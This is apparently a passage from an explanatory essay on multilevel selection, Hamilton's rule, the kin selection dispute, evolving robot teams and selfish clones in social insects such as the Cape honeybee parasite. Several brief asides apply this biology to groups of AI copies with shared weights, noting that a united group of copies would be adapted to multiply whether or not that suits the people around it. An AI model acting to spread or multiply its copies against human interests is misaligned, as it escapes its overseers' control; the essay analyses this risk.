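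| 50% and 50% | 0 | −0.050 | 46.4% |

When one group is all cooperators and the other has none, selection within the groups can't favor non-cooperators, because members of the same group don't differ in whether they cooperate. When both groups have the same share of cooperators, neither outgrows the other, so selection depends only on what an individual loses by cooperating.

### Why the gain runs out

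The equation covers one generation. As Frank notes, in its abstract form it doesn't contain enough information to follow a population through several rounds of selection. Doing that requires an extra assumption about what happens to the groups.

If the two groups in the first row keep growing and nobody moves between them, the cooperators' overall share keeps rising for a while, peaking at about 60 percent after five generations. But their share of the first group falls every generation, and that group soon contains nearly everyone. The difference between the groups then has little effect, and the cooperators' overall share falls along with their share of the first group. It is below 50 percent by the eleventh generation and continues to decline.

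Mixing everyone and dividing them at random into large new groups doesn't help cooperators. Each group would start with about 52.9 percent cooperators, and a generation later the share would be down to 49.4 percent. But if each new group grew from a single founder, it would have either only cooperators or none, and the overall share would rise to 66.9 percent. Repeating this every generation would let cooperators take over. An ant colony founded by one mated queen shows a weaker form of this effect, because her daughters are related but not clones.

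A whole group can also reproduce. *Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection* (2021) models groups that copy themselves, with each copy replacing a randomly chosen group, while members replace one another inside each group. The number $\lambda$ measures the strength of competition between groups relative to competition within them.

A group's output must also affect how many successors it gets. If something cut both groups in the first row back to 100 members after each generation, the cooperative group's faster growth would have no effect, and cooperators would fall to 47.6 percent at once. A company would produce this result if it gave every team of copies the same number of machines regardless of how well the team worked.

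### Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton had reached a simpler condition in 1964. Altruism spreads if

$$rb > c$$

where $c$ is the cost to the altruist, $b$ is the benefit to others, and $r$ is the relatedness between them, all measured in terms of fitness. Liao, Rong and Queller, in *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality*, apply the rule to insect workers, who give up their own reproduction to help relatives.

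Hamilton's rule fits the two groups exactly. One cooperator adds 0.01 to the fitness of each of the 100 copies in its group, itself included, so $b$ is 1 in total, and $c$ is 0.2. Cooperation therefore spreads only if relatedness, $r$, is above 0.2. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011), an earlier article in the same series as Frank's, measures $r$ as the share of all the variation in a trait that lies between groups. In the first row of the table, that share is 0.09 out of 0.25, or 0.36. This agrees with the ordinary meaning of relatedness, since two copies from the same group are of the same type 68 percent of the time, against 50 percent for two copies picked from anywhere, and 68 is 36 percent of the way from 50 to 100.

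The two selection terms then add up to the total variance times $rb - c$. For the first row that is 0.25 × (0.36 − 0.2), or 0.040, as before. Relatedness is 1 in the second row and 0 in the third. The overall share of cooperators would stay the same if they made up about 72 percent of one group and 28 percent of the other.

When relatedness ($r$) is 1, selection favors helping whenever the group gains more than the helper loses. This is the usual reason to expect little conflict among AI copies with the same weights. But $r$ is defined for a trait rather than for a pair of copies, so it can be well below 1 for a habit that copies pass on through notes, even if their weights match.

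### What the kin selection dispute is about

Hamilton's rule describes help as a benefit to relatives (kin selection), while the two-level Price equation describes the same help as a benefit to groups. Biologists have argued about the two descriptions for decades, but *Natural selection. III* treats them as exactly equivalent, since relatedness and the between-group share of variation are the same number.

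The best-known round of the debate began in 2010, when Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson attacked inclusive fitness theory in *Nature*. Inclusive fitness adds up an individual's effects on its own reproduction and that of its relatives, weighting each effect by relatedness. Woodford (2019) recalls in *Evaluating inclusive fitness* that Wilson had once been one of the theory's main proponents, and that 137 scientists signed one of the replies.

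Five years later the two sides had moved somewhat closer. In *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant*, Nowak and Allen (2015) still held that inclusive fitness theory had limited value and accused its defenders of dubious mathematics. But according to *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?* (Queller, Rong and Liao, 2015), Nowak and Allen now explained that the 2010 paper had not meant that relatedness was unimportant, but that other factors decide which species evolve worker castes once relatedness is high and constant. Queller and colleagues replied that this was obvious from Hamilton's rule.

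The dispute is partly about how general the mathematics is. Critics have called the Price equation a tautology, and compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to score one more goal than your opponent. Frank agrees that it is an identity, but thinks an identity can still show which quantities matter. Hamilton's rule works neatly for the two groups because each cooperator adds the same benefit however many others there are. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) offers a version meant to settle when the rule holds. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, sees that version as part of a growing theory of cooperation in which the benefits don't simply add up. In November 2026, Wild and West defended the original concept in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* against a proposal to replace it in textbooks.

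The other part is about causes, which algebra can't settle. Martins and Nomura (2026), in *Beyond formal equivalence*, reviewed 94 studies and concluded that the two camps often ask different questions. Some ask how group structure changes the course of evolution, and others ask what adaptations are for. A positive between-group term does not prove that anything happened at the level of the group. For example, a group that happens to have many sharp-eyed animals will do better even if its members ignore each other.

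Martins and Nomura also distinguish between counting individuals and counting groups. The example of the two groups counts individuals, and the groups matter only as surroundings that raise or lower a copy's fitness. Counting the daughter colonies that an ant nest founds is an example of counting groups. A team of AI copies could do very well when individuals are counted without ever producing another team.

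### When a group counts as an adapted unit

Even strong selection between groups does not make a group resemble an organism. Gardner and Grafen (2009), in *Capturing the superorganism*, asked when biologists may treat a group as if it were trying to maximise its own reproduction, as they already do with single animals. They looked for six links between the mathematics of selection and optimisation. For example, no rare mutant should be able to spread if every group already does as well as a group can, but at least one possible mutant should be able to spread if all groups fall equally short.

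All six links hold if the members of each group are clones. Four hold if members differ genetically but competition inside the group is fully suppressed, so that every member has the same expected reproductive success. None is guaranteed if members differ and compete.

Suppressing competition within a group is slightly less effective than making the group a clone, because a better kind of group may need several types of member at once. The right rare mutants may not end up together, so groups can get stuck in a state that is stable but not the best available. In a clone, one mutant founder is enough, because every member inherits the change.

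No real species meets either condition perfectly. Gardner and Grafen think the idea is still useful where selection within the group is negligible. They regard honeybee colonies as good candidates because worker policing prevents nearly all selfish reproduction. But they deny that policing is itself an adaptation of the colony, since the colony becomes a unit only once policing is in place. They also reject sterile workers as the defining mark of a superorganism, because a group of clones qualifies without them and because sterile workers can still be in conflict over how many males and how many young queens the colony raises.

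*Group adaptation, formal darwinism and contextual analysis* re-examines these conditions and distinguishes two ways of reading the links, which have different implications. More recently, *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2026) extends the mathematics to ant-like colonies of one queen and many workers that never reproduce. All selection is between colonies in this model, and if the queen's genes alone determine what the colony is like, all six links hold. If the workers' genes matter too, one of the links can become trivial unless the workers are related to the queen. The model assumes that workers are completely sterile, so it does not show that colonies can keep them from reproducing.

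A thousand copies of one file of weights look like Gardner and Grafen's first case. But their proof requires a relatedness of 1 for every trait, so it does not cover copies whose lasting notes or memories differ. Their model also includes nobody outside the groups, and a perfectly united group in their theory maximises its own reproduction. If a group of AI copies met the conditions, it would be well adapted to multiply, whether or not that suited the people around it.

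### Evolving teams of robots

Engineers have tested the different combinations of relatedness and selection on robots. In an early experiment, described in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009) evolved simulated teams of ten small wheeled robots that pushed tokens to one side of an arena. Each robot had a neural network whose 32 connection weights served as its genes.

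Some teams were clonal, meaning all ten robots had the same genes. In the mixed teams, teammates were no more genetically alike than robots from different teams. In half of the experiments, the software chose parents by their individual scores, and in the other half it chose whole teams by their combined scores, as breeders have done with groups of animals. Each population had 100 teams and evolved for 300 generations. The researchers ran every combination of team type and selection method 20 times on each of three tasks.

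The first task had only small tokens, which a robot could push alone to earn a point for itself. The second had only large tokens, which took at least two robots to push and earned a point for every member of the team, including those that had not helped. The third had both kinds, so a robot that pushed small tokens earned points for itself and still got a point for each large token its teammates pushed. Helping with the large tokens was therefore altruistic.

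Mixed teams with individual selection did best on the first task, partly because they tried out ten times as many different sets of genes. Their lead over the clonal teams disappeared when the researchers removed this advantage. On the second task, clonal teams did better, by up to 70 percent.

The third task most closely resembles the case of the two groups of AI copies. Clonal teams again scored highest, with no significant difference between selecting individuals and selecting teams. This is what the Price equation predicts, since the within-group term is zero for clones. Mixed teams with individual selection collected most of the small tokens and few of the large ones. Mixed teams with team selection favoured the large tokens but scored no better, because good robots were often in bad teams and selection could not easily pick them out.

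Waibel and colleagues then changed the rewards partway through an experiment on mixed teams with individual selection. For the first 300 generations, each of the two robots that moved a large token received five points, and the robots evolved to prefer large tokens. After that, each of the ten team members received one point instead. The total reward was the same, but cooperation quickly collapsed, and 200 generations later the robots were collecting a larger proportion of the small tokens. Selection had favored robots that outscored their teammates, even though this lowered team scores and left nearly every robot worse off.

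The first experiment left out partly related teams and tasks that reward specialisation. In a follow-up, *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) found that altruism in foraging robots depends on relatedness, costs and benefits. The review *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes the result as a quantitative confirmation of Hamilton's rule. Another group found a similar contrast in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, where robots paired with clones evolved to help each other often, while robots with unrelated partners helped less than they would have by chance.

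These robots were far simpler than current AI systems, and they could influence what got copied only through their scores. The 2009 arena also held no outsiders for a united team to exploit. Unlike an insect colony, a clonal team could never have a selfish mutant arise within it, because the software mutated each set of genes before cloning it.

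## How colonies suppress selfish workers, and the clones that break through

Many insect workers can be selfish, because a worker with functioning ovaries can have sons without mating. She normally can't have daughters, because they develop from fertilised eggs. Yet in a honeybee hive with a queen, fewer than one worker in a thousand tries to have sons. The workers' relatedness explains part of this restraint, but more of it is because nestmates destroy worker-laid eggs. In some species, the workers can no longer lay at all.

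### One queen, one mate

In a colony with a single queen, relatedness depends on how many males she mated with. A male has only one set of chromosomes, so all his sperm carry the same genes. Daughters of one mother and one father share everything they got from him and, on average, half of what they got from her, which gives a relatedness of 0.75. Their relatedness to their brothers, who have no father, is 0.25, so the average over both sexes is 0.5, as in an ordinary family. Relatedness among daughters falls to 0.5 if the queen mates with two males, and to 0.3 if she mates with ten, about the usual number for a honeybee.

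The traditional view is that high relatedness came first and made it worthwhile for daughters to stay and help. E. O. Wilson proposed the opposite order. He thought insects began living in groups because nesting alone was risky, and the groups became families later because their members didn't move far.

Hughes and three colleagues (2008) tested the two ideas with mating records for 267 species of social ants, bees and wasps. Colonies with workers evolved nine separate times in these insects, and the records covered eight of those lineages. The researchers placed the species on a family tree and estimated that the earliest social females in all eight lineages mated with only one male. Under their model, the probability of error for each lineage ranged from less than 0.01 percent for one small group of wasps to about 4 percent for the lineage that includes paper wasps and hornets.

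Queens that regularly mate with several males appeared later, and only in lineages whose workers could no longer mate and take over as queen. This fits the traditional view that a worker who can still breed for herself has less reason to stay if the colony's young are not close relatives. Once workers have lost that option, a queen can take more mates without losing her workforce.

According to Scientific American's *Monogamy and the Queen Bee*, Wilson objected that the data left out many lineages that had never evolved such colonies, and that multiple mating had explanations unrelated to kinship. *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* develops the point about missing lineages. If nearly all the ancestors of these insects mated once, those that became social would have mated once too, whether or not it helped them. The same method could show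 that every social lineage had ancestors whose males came from unfertilised eggs, since the whole group shares that trait. This is a fair objection to the ancestral result, but it doesn't explain why heavy multiple mating occurs only where workers cannot become queens.

Models have not settled whether single mating was necessary for worker colonies to evolve. *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies* distinguishes sterility that helps relatives from sterility that harms them. If a gene for sterility also makes its carriers bad at their work, the whole colony suffers, and the gene spreads more easily when the victims are only half-sisters. Single mating slows the evolution of this kind of sterility, which is spiteful rather than altruistic. *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* finds that workers could evolve even under double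 or triple mating if colonies grew fast enough. At the growth rate measured in one living wasp species, however, they could evolve only under single mating. Boomsma (2025), in *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera*, objects that another model of this kind describes situations that have never occurred in nature. It seems safe to conclude that single mating made worker colonies much easier to evolve, but not that it was indispensable.

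### Why relatedness is not enough

Even full sisters would be expected to cheat fairly often if nobody stopped them. Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* how many workers would lay eggs in a colony without enforcement.

Suppose that $e$ workers lay eggs and do nothing else, while $w$ workers do all the work. Now suppose that one more worker switches to laying. Her sons would take about $1/e$ of the places for males, mostly from the sons of other workers. If her own son counts as 1, a nephew counts as $r$, the relatedness among workers, so she gains $(1-r)/e$. But the colony loses $1/w$ of its output, which consists of young queens and males that each count as $r$ to her, and this costs her $2r/w$. Selection stops favouring extra layers when the gain equals the cost, which happens when the share of workers that lay is

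$$\frac{e}{e+w} = \frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

The share is 14 percent if the queen mated once, 33 percent if she mated twice and 54 percent for honeybees. In a perfect clone $r$ is 1, so the share is zero.

In honeybee colonies that have lost their queen, about 40 percent of workers lay eggs, which is close to the predicted figure. These colonies raise a last batch of males before they die out. In colonies with a queen, only 0.01 to 0.1 percent of workers lay. Honeybee workers are therefore among the least selfish known, even though their relatedness is low.

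### Policing

Ratnieks and Visscher offered an explanation in 1989. A worker's genetic relatedness is 0.5 to her own sons and 0.25 to the queen's sons, who are her brothers. Her relatedness to another worker's son, her nephew, is 0.375 if the queen mated once, but below 0.25 if the queen mated with more than two males. Honeybee queens mate with many males, so a worker would do best to raise her own sons, but should prefer her brothers to her nephews. Each worker therefore gains by destroying eggs that other workers lay.

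Ratnieks and Visscher tested this by giving honeybee workers male eggs laid by queens and by other workers, and the workers discriminated strongly against the worker-laid eggs. Researchers usually run such tests by moving eggs with forceps into cells of a test colony and counting how many survive. *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* reports that workers in these experiments killed about 98 percent of worker-laid eggs but also about half of the queen's, which would make policing very wasteful. Much of the loss of queen-laid eggs came from the method. When researchers left the queen's eggs where she had laid them, workers mistakenly removed only 9.6 percent of those in male cells and 4.1 percent of those in worker cells over two days. The queen then refilled most of the emptied cells within three days.

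If policing deters workers from laying, fewer should try in species that police more effectively. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) compared the honeybee with nine species of wasp, all with one queen per colony. They measured how effective policing was by how much worse worker-laid eggs survived than queen-laid ones. At 98 percent, a worker's egg is only 2 percent as likely to survive as a queen's. They also dissected workers to see how many had active ovaries. Five of the ten species show the pattern.

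| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Workers laying, with a queen | Workers laying, without a queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| Common wasp (*Vespula vulgaris*) | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% |
| Hornet (*Vespa crabro*) | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Red wasp (*Vespula rufa*) | 0.58 | 72.3% | 9.2% | 20.0% |
| Paper wasp (*Polistes chinensis*) | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

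Across all ten species, the correlation between policing and laying was −0.94. Workers laid more in species where they were more closely related, the opposite of what a simple reading of Hamilton's rule would suggest. Wenseleers and Ratnieks attribute this to policing, because low relatedness favours policing, which discourages laying. In queenless colonies, where policing stops, more closely related workers did lay less, with a correlation of −0.79.

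The sample has only ten species, and one of them, the paper wasp, is far from the others on both measures. But the main result held when Wenseleers and Ratnieks allowed for shared ancestry. The comparison with queenless colonies is also imperfect, because losing the queen ends both the policing and the workers' chance to raise more sisters. Still, honeybee workers rarely lay eggs when a queen is present but readily lay them without one, so relatedness alone clearly doesn't explain their restraint in normal colonies.

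Policing workers mostly eat other workers' eggs and leave the layers unharmed, so they deter laying through selection over generations. Workers that waste effort on doomed eggs contribute less to the next generation than workers that forage, so laying gradually declines. Some ants act more directly by attacking a worker with active ovaries, which may then shrink.

Policing can also evolve without any preference for brothers over nephews. Hornet queens usually have one effective mate, so hornet workers are more closely related to their nephews than to their brothers, yet they still kill worker-laid eggs. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* contrasts the relatedness explanation with an efficiency explanation, in which policing spreads because worker reproduction reduces the colony's output. Ratnieks and Wenseleers cite an analysis of more than 100 species in which relatedness predicted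 where policing occurs, but they agree that it leaves much of the variation unexplained.

Policing is not foolproof either. Some honeybee workers lay eggs that escape it, possibly because the eggs smell like a queen's. In two Asian honeybee species, workers lay eggs in unrelated colonies that have lost their queens and stopped policing. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill the queen, who is their mother and does much of the policing.

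### Castes as a point of no return

A female larva can be selfish by developing into a queen instead of a worker. Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate that if larvae could choose, about 20 percent would do this in swarming species whose queens mate once, and 56 percent in honeybees. Only about 0.01 percent of honeybee larvae become queens, because a queen needs a large cell and a diet of royal jelly, and adult workers decide what the larvae eat. In the stingless bee genus *Melipona*, queens are no larger than workers and grow up in the same kind of sealed cell, so workers cannot prevent a larva from becoming a queen by underfeeding her. Up to 20 percent of *Melipona* females develop into queens, and the workers kill all but the one or two that the colony needs each year.

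Over longer periods, workers can lose the physical ability to reproduce. Honeybee workers can no longer mate but can still lay male eggs, which is why the hive needs policing. For *Comprehensive analysis of male-free reproduction in Monomorium triviale*, Idogawa, Sasaki and colleagues (2021) collected 333 nests of this small Japanese ant. They found that queens produce both workers and new queens without mating, while the workers, unlike honeybee workers, are completely sterile. A selfish mutation in one of these workers dies with her because she has no offspring.

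Boomsma and Gawne (2018), in *Superorganismality and caste differentiation as points of no return*, also define superorganisms by anatomy and regard the evolution of an unmated worker caste as irreversible. They object to the term "eusocial" because it groups these colonies with many kinds of cooperative breeding in which helpers might still become breeders. In their view, the genes of a worker who can never mate can persist only through the colony's reproduction.

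More than a dozen ant lineages have lost the worker caste, according to Trible, Chandra and colleagues (2023), in *A caste differentiation mutant elucidates the evolution of ant social parasites*. All the known workerless species live inside the colonies of other ants, whose workers feed them and raise their young. So fixed castes seem to rule out a return to solitary life, but not a shift to parasitism.

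### The Cape honeybee clone

The best-documented case of clones evading suppression began with one worker of the Cape honeybee, *Apis mellifera capensis*, which lives in the far south of South Africa. *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees* (Wallberg, Pirk and colleagues, 2016) explains that when a Cape worker lays an unfertilised egg, two nuclei inside it usually fuse and restore the double set of chromosomes. More than 99 percent of such eggs develop into females, compared with fewer than 1 percent in other subspecies. A Cape worker can thus have daughters without mating, and these daughters are nearly copies of her.

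Cape workers also have more egg-producing tubes in their ovaries, 10 to 20 compared with the usual 1 to 5. The parasitic workers produce queen pheromones, the chemical signals a queen uses to keep workers sterile, and live for three to five months instead of six weeks.

In their home range, Cape honeybee workers mostly behave like other honeybee workers while the queen is present. The exception is during swarming, when a colony divides and 40 to 60 percent of the young queens it raises are daughters of workers. Asexual reproduction therefore lets Cape workers get around the caste barrier, since a worker's daughter can head a colony.

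In 1990 Cape workers began invading colonies of the neighbouring subspecies, *A. m. scutellata*, on a large scale. *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies* (Neumann and Pirk, 2019) reports that all the parasitic Cape workers in the range of *scutellata* descend from a single worker. Her descendants now occupy about 275,000 square kilometres, somewhat more than the area of the United Kingdom, and destroy thousands of colonies a year.

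Mumoki, Pirk and colleagues (2018) describe how a takeover happens in *Reproductive parasitism by worker honey bees suppressed by queens*. Workers of the clone enter a colony, often one that has already lost its queen, and become false queens. They activate their ovaries and produce a queen-like scent, and the host workers feed them the protein-rich food they need to keep laying. If the real queen is still alive, the parasites compete with her chemically, and she usually dies. No new host workers are then born, and the remaining hosts raise more and more parasites, which put most of their energy into eggs. The colony eventually collapses.

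Selection within the host colony favours the parasites that become dominant fastest, even though this helps to destroy the colony they all depend on for food. In an ordinary lineage, colony-level selection would eliminate such parasites, because their colony would die without founding others. The clone escapes this by moving to another host colony.

A healthy host queen seems to hold the parasites back. Mumoki and colleagues expected the clone's workers to ignore a foreign queen, but only 11 percent of the 28 they collected from colonies with a living queen had active ovaries, compared with all 36 from colonies without one. The bees came from the field, so the two groups may also have differed in age or in how long they had lived with their hosts.

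Host workers can also learn to reject the clone's workers. Neumann and Pirk put 50 newly emerged workers of the clone into each of four colonies, along with 50 ordinary Cape workers and 50 unrelated workers of the hosts' own subspecies. Ten days later they removed the survivors, and 36 hours after that they repeated the experiment with new bees. The clone's average daily mortality rose from 19.7 percent in the first round to 39.4 percent in the second, a larger rise than in either of the other groups. Cape workers need about six and a half days to start laying, so many of the clone's workers would have died before they could lay. The clone's uniformity may have contributed to the rise, because bees that had learned to recognise one member could recognise the others.

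It is less clear how much genetic change a breakout requires. Crossing experiments had suggested that a single recessive gene lets Cape workers produce daughters, and one group proposed a specific deletion as the cause. A later study could not reproduce the association and found the deletion in subspecies whose workers cannot produce daughters. Wallberg and colleagues compared the genomes of 10 Cape bees and 20 other African honeybees and found signs of recent selection in several parts of the genome. Their Cape bees came from the native range, so the comparison shows what distinguishes the subspecies, but not what turned one of its workers into the ancestor of an invasive clone.

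The Cape honeybee case is mainly evidence about how clones treat outsiders. The parasites' relatedness to one another is close to 1, but this gives them no reason to spare colonies of another subspecies.

### Cheats in an ant without queens

The Japanese ant *Pristomyrmex punctatus* has cheats that live among workers of their own species. Satow, Satoh and Hirota (2013), in *Colony Fusion in a Parthenogenetic Ant, Pristomyrmex punctatus*, explain that the species has no queens. Every young worker lays a few eggs, averaging 0.14 a day, which develop into females without fertilisation. She later stops laying and goes out to forage.

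The cheats are larger than normal workers. They also lay more eggs and do little of the shared work, so Ducasse, Arnal and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer*, describe them as a form of "social cancer". In laboratory groups, Shigeto Dobata and Kazuki Tsuji found that cheats survived and reproduced better than the workers in the same group, but that groups of only cheats failed to produce offspring. In terms of the two-level Price equation, selection favours the cheats within groups but works against them between groups.

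An infested nest contains at least two clones, one of which exploits the other. The cheats belong to a separate genetic lineage and cannot produce normal workers, so this is not a case of one clone's members turning on each other. Relatedness may be close to 1 within each clone and still be low between a cheat and the worker that feeds her.

Two clones can end up in one nest fairly easily. Satow and colleagues put 500 ants from each of two distant colonies into a container with a single nesting place, and repeated this with eight pairs of colonies. On the first day, about three in ten test encounters ended in biting. By the end of the fifth day, the fighting had stopped and the colonies shared the nest. They stayed together even when the researchers offered them two new nests. In the wild, colonies may merge like this when they compete for winter shelter. Satow and colleagues proposed fusion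 to explain why many normal colonies contain several clones, not to explain the cheats, but it would also give a cheating lineage access to new workers.

Even so, the cheats are rare. They make up less than 4 percent of an infested colony, and Satow and colleagues found them in only three of the more than 200 colonies they collected over five years, although an earlier survey had found them in many colonies of one population. Ducasse and colleagues argue that cheats generally do best in disturbed surroundings with plenty of resources, and they cite food supply as an apparent factor in this ant. That might explain the patchy distribution, but the hypothesis covers many kinds of organism, and the evidence from insects is thin.

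### A queen-like mutant in the clonal raider ant

A selfish variant did arise inside a clone of the clonal raider ant, *Ooceraea biroi*. This species has no queens either, and its wingless workers reproduce asexually. Trible and colleagues noticed some young ants with wings in their laboratory colonies. Nobody had reported wings in females of the species before.

To find out whether the wings were hereditary, the researchers exchanged eggs between the two types. Winged ants' eggs always produced winged ants and normal workers' eggs always produced normal ones, whichever type raised them. Standard genetic markers showed no difference between the winged mutants and normal ants, so their measured relatedness was 1, although it was lower for the trait that distinguished them.

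The mutants have larger eyes and ovaries than normal workers, as queens do, but are only about 4 percent longer. In two closely related species that still have queens, the queens are 16 and 22 percent longer than the workers. Parasitic ants that have lost their worker caste typically have the features of a queen on a worker-sized body.

The mutants also behave less like workers. They laid 0.43 eggs a day, compared with 0.19 for normal ants. The species feeds by raiding other ants' nests, and a scout that finds prey goes home to recruit a raiding party. In colonies of eight mutants and eight normal ants, normal scouts started 6.75 raids on average and mutant scouts 1.5. All-mutant colonies raided about as often as normal colonies, but with fewer than four ants per raid instead of nearly nine.

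The mutants lay twice as many eggs as normal ants, which should let them take over, but their larvae survived less well than normal larvae when the two competed. Many mutants also died while emerging from the pupa, perhaps because their wings got in the way. All the mutant pupae survived when they made up 10 percent of the pupae or less, but only about 50 percent survived when they made up more than half. Normal pupae had a survival rate of 98.5 percent whatever the mix. In colonies where mutants were a minority, their share stayed about the same in the next generation. The mutation therefore persisted in these experiments with the help of normal ants, but it did not spread, at least over one generation.

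Trible and colleagues compared the genomes of 2 mutants and 15 normal ants. The mutants had only nine new single-letter mutations, which suggests that they had arisen a few generations earlier. The main difference was a stretch of one chromosome with 186 genes. Normal ants carry two different versions of it, and the mutants have the same version twice. Asexual reproduction can cause this when it reshuffles chromosomes in the egg. If this stretch is the cause, as Trible and colleagues suspect, the mutants needed no new gene, because normal ants already carry the queen-like version and it takes effect when the other version is lost. They can't rule out the 28 smaller genetic changes they found elsewhere, but they saw no intermediate forms, so the mutants seem likely to have arisen in a single step.

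Here an ant that depends on other ants' labour appeared inside a normal colony within a few generations. Biologists had usually assumed that parasitic ants evolve gradually, starting with forms that can still live on their own. A set of selfish traits can apparently emerge together, which leaves colony-level selection little time to remove them one by one.

### Why clones police one another

Serafino Teseo and colleagues found policing in this same clonal raider ant, even though it would seem unnecessary in a clone, where the formula for laying workers predicts no selfish layers. The ant's colonies alternate between a phase when the workers lay eggs together and one when they stop laying and raise the larvae. Workers whose ovaries stay active during the second phase smell different, and their nestmates attack and often kill them.

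Only the efficiency explanation can work here, because a worker is equally related to every nestmate's eggs. A colony does better when its workers lay in sync, because larvae that hatch at the wrong time need care when the other workers are due to start laying again. If killing a worker who lays out of sync saves the colony more offspring than her labour would have added, every ant in the clone benefits genetically, including the victim, whose genes survive in her sisters.

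Ants with the same genome still differ in age, nutrition and experience, and chance affects how they develop. Some fail to respond to the signals that stop the others from laying eggs. Such an ant has no evolutionary conflict of interest with her nestmates. She is closer to a faulty cell, which a healthy body also destroys. Similarly, an AI system that malfunctioned could waste the resources of a group of identical copies without any selection for selfishness.

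Policing that evolved to catch faults will not necessarily catch mutants. Trible and colleagues saw no aggression from normal ants towards the queen-like mutants, which lay more eggs and forage less. They did not set out to test policing, but it looks as though a mutant that keeps to the shared timetable can do less than its share of the work without being attacked.

### What the breakouts share

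Each breakout began with a heritable change. Workers that merely malfunction, like the badly timed raider ants, can harm a colony, but their daughters are no more likely than other workers' daughters to repeat the fault. The daughters of cheats and parasites, however, are cheats and parasites too. All three lineages reproduce without mating, so daughters inherit the whole successful combination of traits, which sex would break up in every generation.

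Clonal lineages can also multiply without waiting for the colony to reproduce. An ordinary honeybee worker who evades policing produces only sons, who cannot lay eggs and must find a queen from another colony to mate with. A surplus *Melipona* queen can neither work nor found a nest on her own. But the daughters of a Cape honeybee worker, a *Pristomyrmex* cheat or a mutant raider ant can lay eggs themselves. These lineages still need other workers' labour, but their numbers can grow while the host colony shrinks.

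Finally, the lineage needs a way into other colonies. A tumour has heritable mutations and cells that multiply on their own, but it nearly always dies with the body it grew in. The Cape clone has killed its hosts for decades and survived because its workers reach new hives. The *Pristomyrmex* cheats live in several colonies, so they or their ancestors must have moved between colonies somehow. Researchers keep the queen-like raider ants supplied with normal workers, and nobody knows whether these mutants could find new hosts in the wild before they ruined the old ones.

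## Evidence that selection acts on whole colonies, and what happens when it stops

Selection among colonies can keep cheats and parasites rare only if colonies differ in heritable traits that affect how many daughter colonies they found. Biologists can rarely check this in the wild, because a long-lived ant colony may found daughters for twenty years, and the young queens fly away before digging their nests.

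### Harvester ants in a drought

The biologist Deborah Gordon and her colleagues have taken a yearly census of red harvester ant colonies near Rodeo, New Mexico, since 1985. Their site covers ten hectares of desert and holds about 300 colonies. Each colony has one queen and lasts 20 to 30 years, while its workers live only a year.

*Colony life history and lifetime reproductive success of red harvester ant colonies* used DNA to match daughter colonies with their mothers. Ingram, Pilko and colleagues collected 20 workers from each of 265 colonies in 2010 and compared five highly variable stretches of their DNA. They inferred each queen's genes from those of her workers. Then they looked for her mother among the queens whose colonies had been old enough to produce her, and accepted a match only if a statistical program gave it a probability of at least 80 percent in three separate runs. They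 found the mothers of 146 of the 247 colonies they tested as possible daughters.

Colonies differed greatly in how many daughter colonies they produced. Of 199 colonies old enough to have daughters, only 49 had any on the site. Those 49 averaged nearly three each, and the most successful had eight. Some of the other 150 probably had daughters outside the site, where nobody sampled. Several families had already reached a third or fourth generation on the ten-hectare site.

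Ingram and colleagues found that the number of young queens a colony sent out was a poor guide to its success. Across 29 colonies, the number counted in 1997 was unrelated to how many daughter colonies each had founded by 2010. About 99 percent of the young queens at a mating swarm never found a colony, so luck and the quality of the survivors may matter more than numbers. Daughter colonies are much harder to count, but their number is a closer measure of a colony's fitness.

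Gordon linked this success to restraint in foraging. A harvester ant loses water while searching for seeds in the sun and gets water from the fats in the seeds she eats, so a colony has to lose water to obtain it. An ant waiting inside the nest is more likely to go out if she keeps meeting foragers returning with food. The amount of foraging therefore depends on how thousands of workers respond to one another, as well as on the weather.

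Observers measure a colony's restraint by counting the ants that cross an imaginary line over each foraging trail in 30 seconds, then comparing dry days with humid ones. Gordon, Steiner and colleagues (2023), in *Harvester ant colonies differ in collective behavioural plasticity to regulate water loss*, made these counts in five summers between 2016 and 2021. They classed a colony as restrained if it foraged at least 20 percent less on the driest days in most of the years they watched it. Of the 93 colonies watched for at least two years, 35 met this standard and 22 rarely or never cut back. Each colony's workforce turned over completely from one year to the next, so the difference belonged to the colony rather than to particular ants.

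The main result, from 2013, is that colonies that foraged less when it was hot and dry were more likely to have daughter colonies (summarised in Gordon, 2015, *From division of labor to the collective behavior of social insects*). Collecting less food did not shorten their lives, since a colony stores seeds for many months. Gordon doesn't know how saving water leads to more daughter colonies, but suggests that the young queens may set out better hydrated.

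The evidence on heredity is weaker. Gordon reports that daughter colonies resembled their mothers in which days they cut back, and takes this as a sign that the trait is heritable. Learning can't explain the resemblance, because daughter colonies are about 150 metres from their mothers on average and their workers never meet. Shared ground probably doesn't explain it either, because the colonies that cut back are scattered across the site. But the resemblance could also come from something other than genes that a queen passes on in her eggs. Comparing mothers with daughters also leaves out the males, who supply half of the workers' genes. In 2023 Gordon and colleagues still wrote only that natural selection could shape the behaviour if it is heritable.

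The advantage of restraint may not last either. The drought has deepened since about 2003, and with less food on the ground a colony needs a larger area to survive. Gordon and colleagues now think restrained colonies may fail to store enough, especially if their neighbours keep foraging on dry days. A generation of colonies takes nearly eight years, so selection among them may be slow to respond.

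### Breeding hives for pollen

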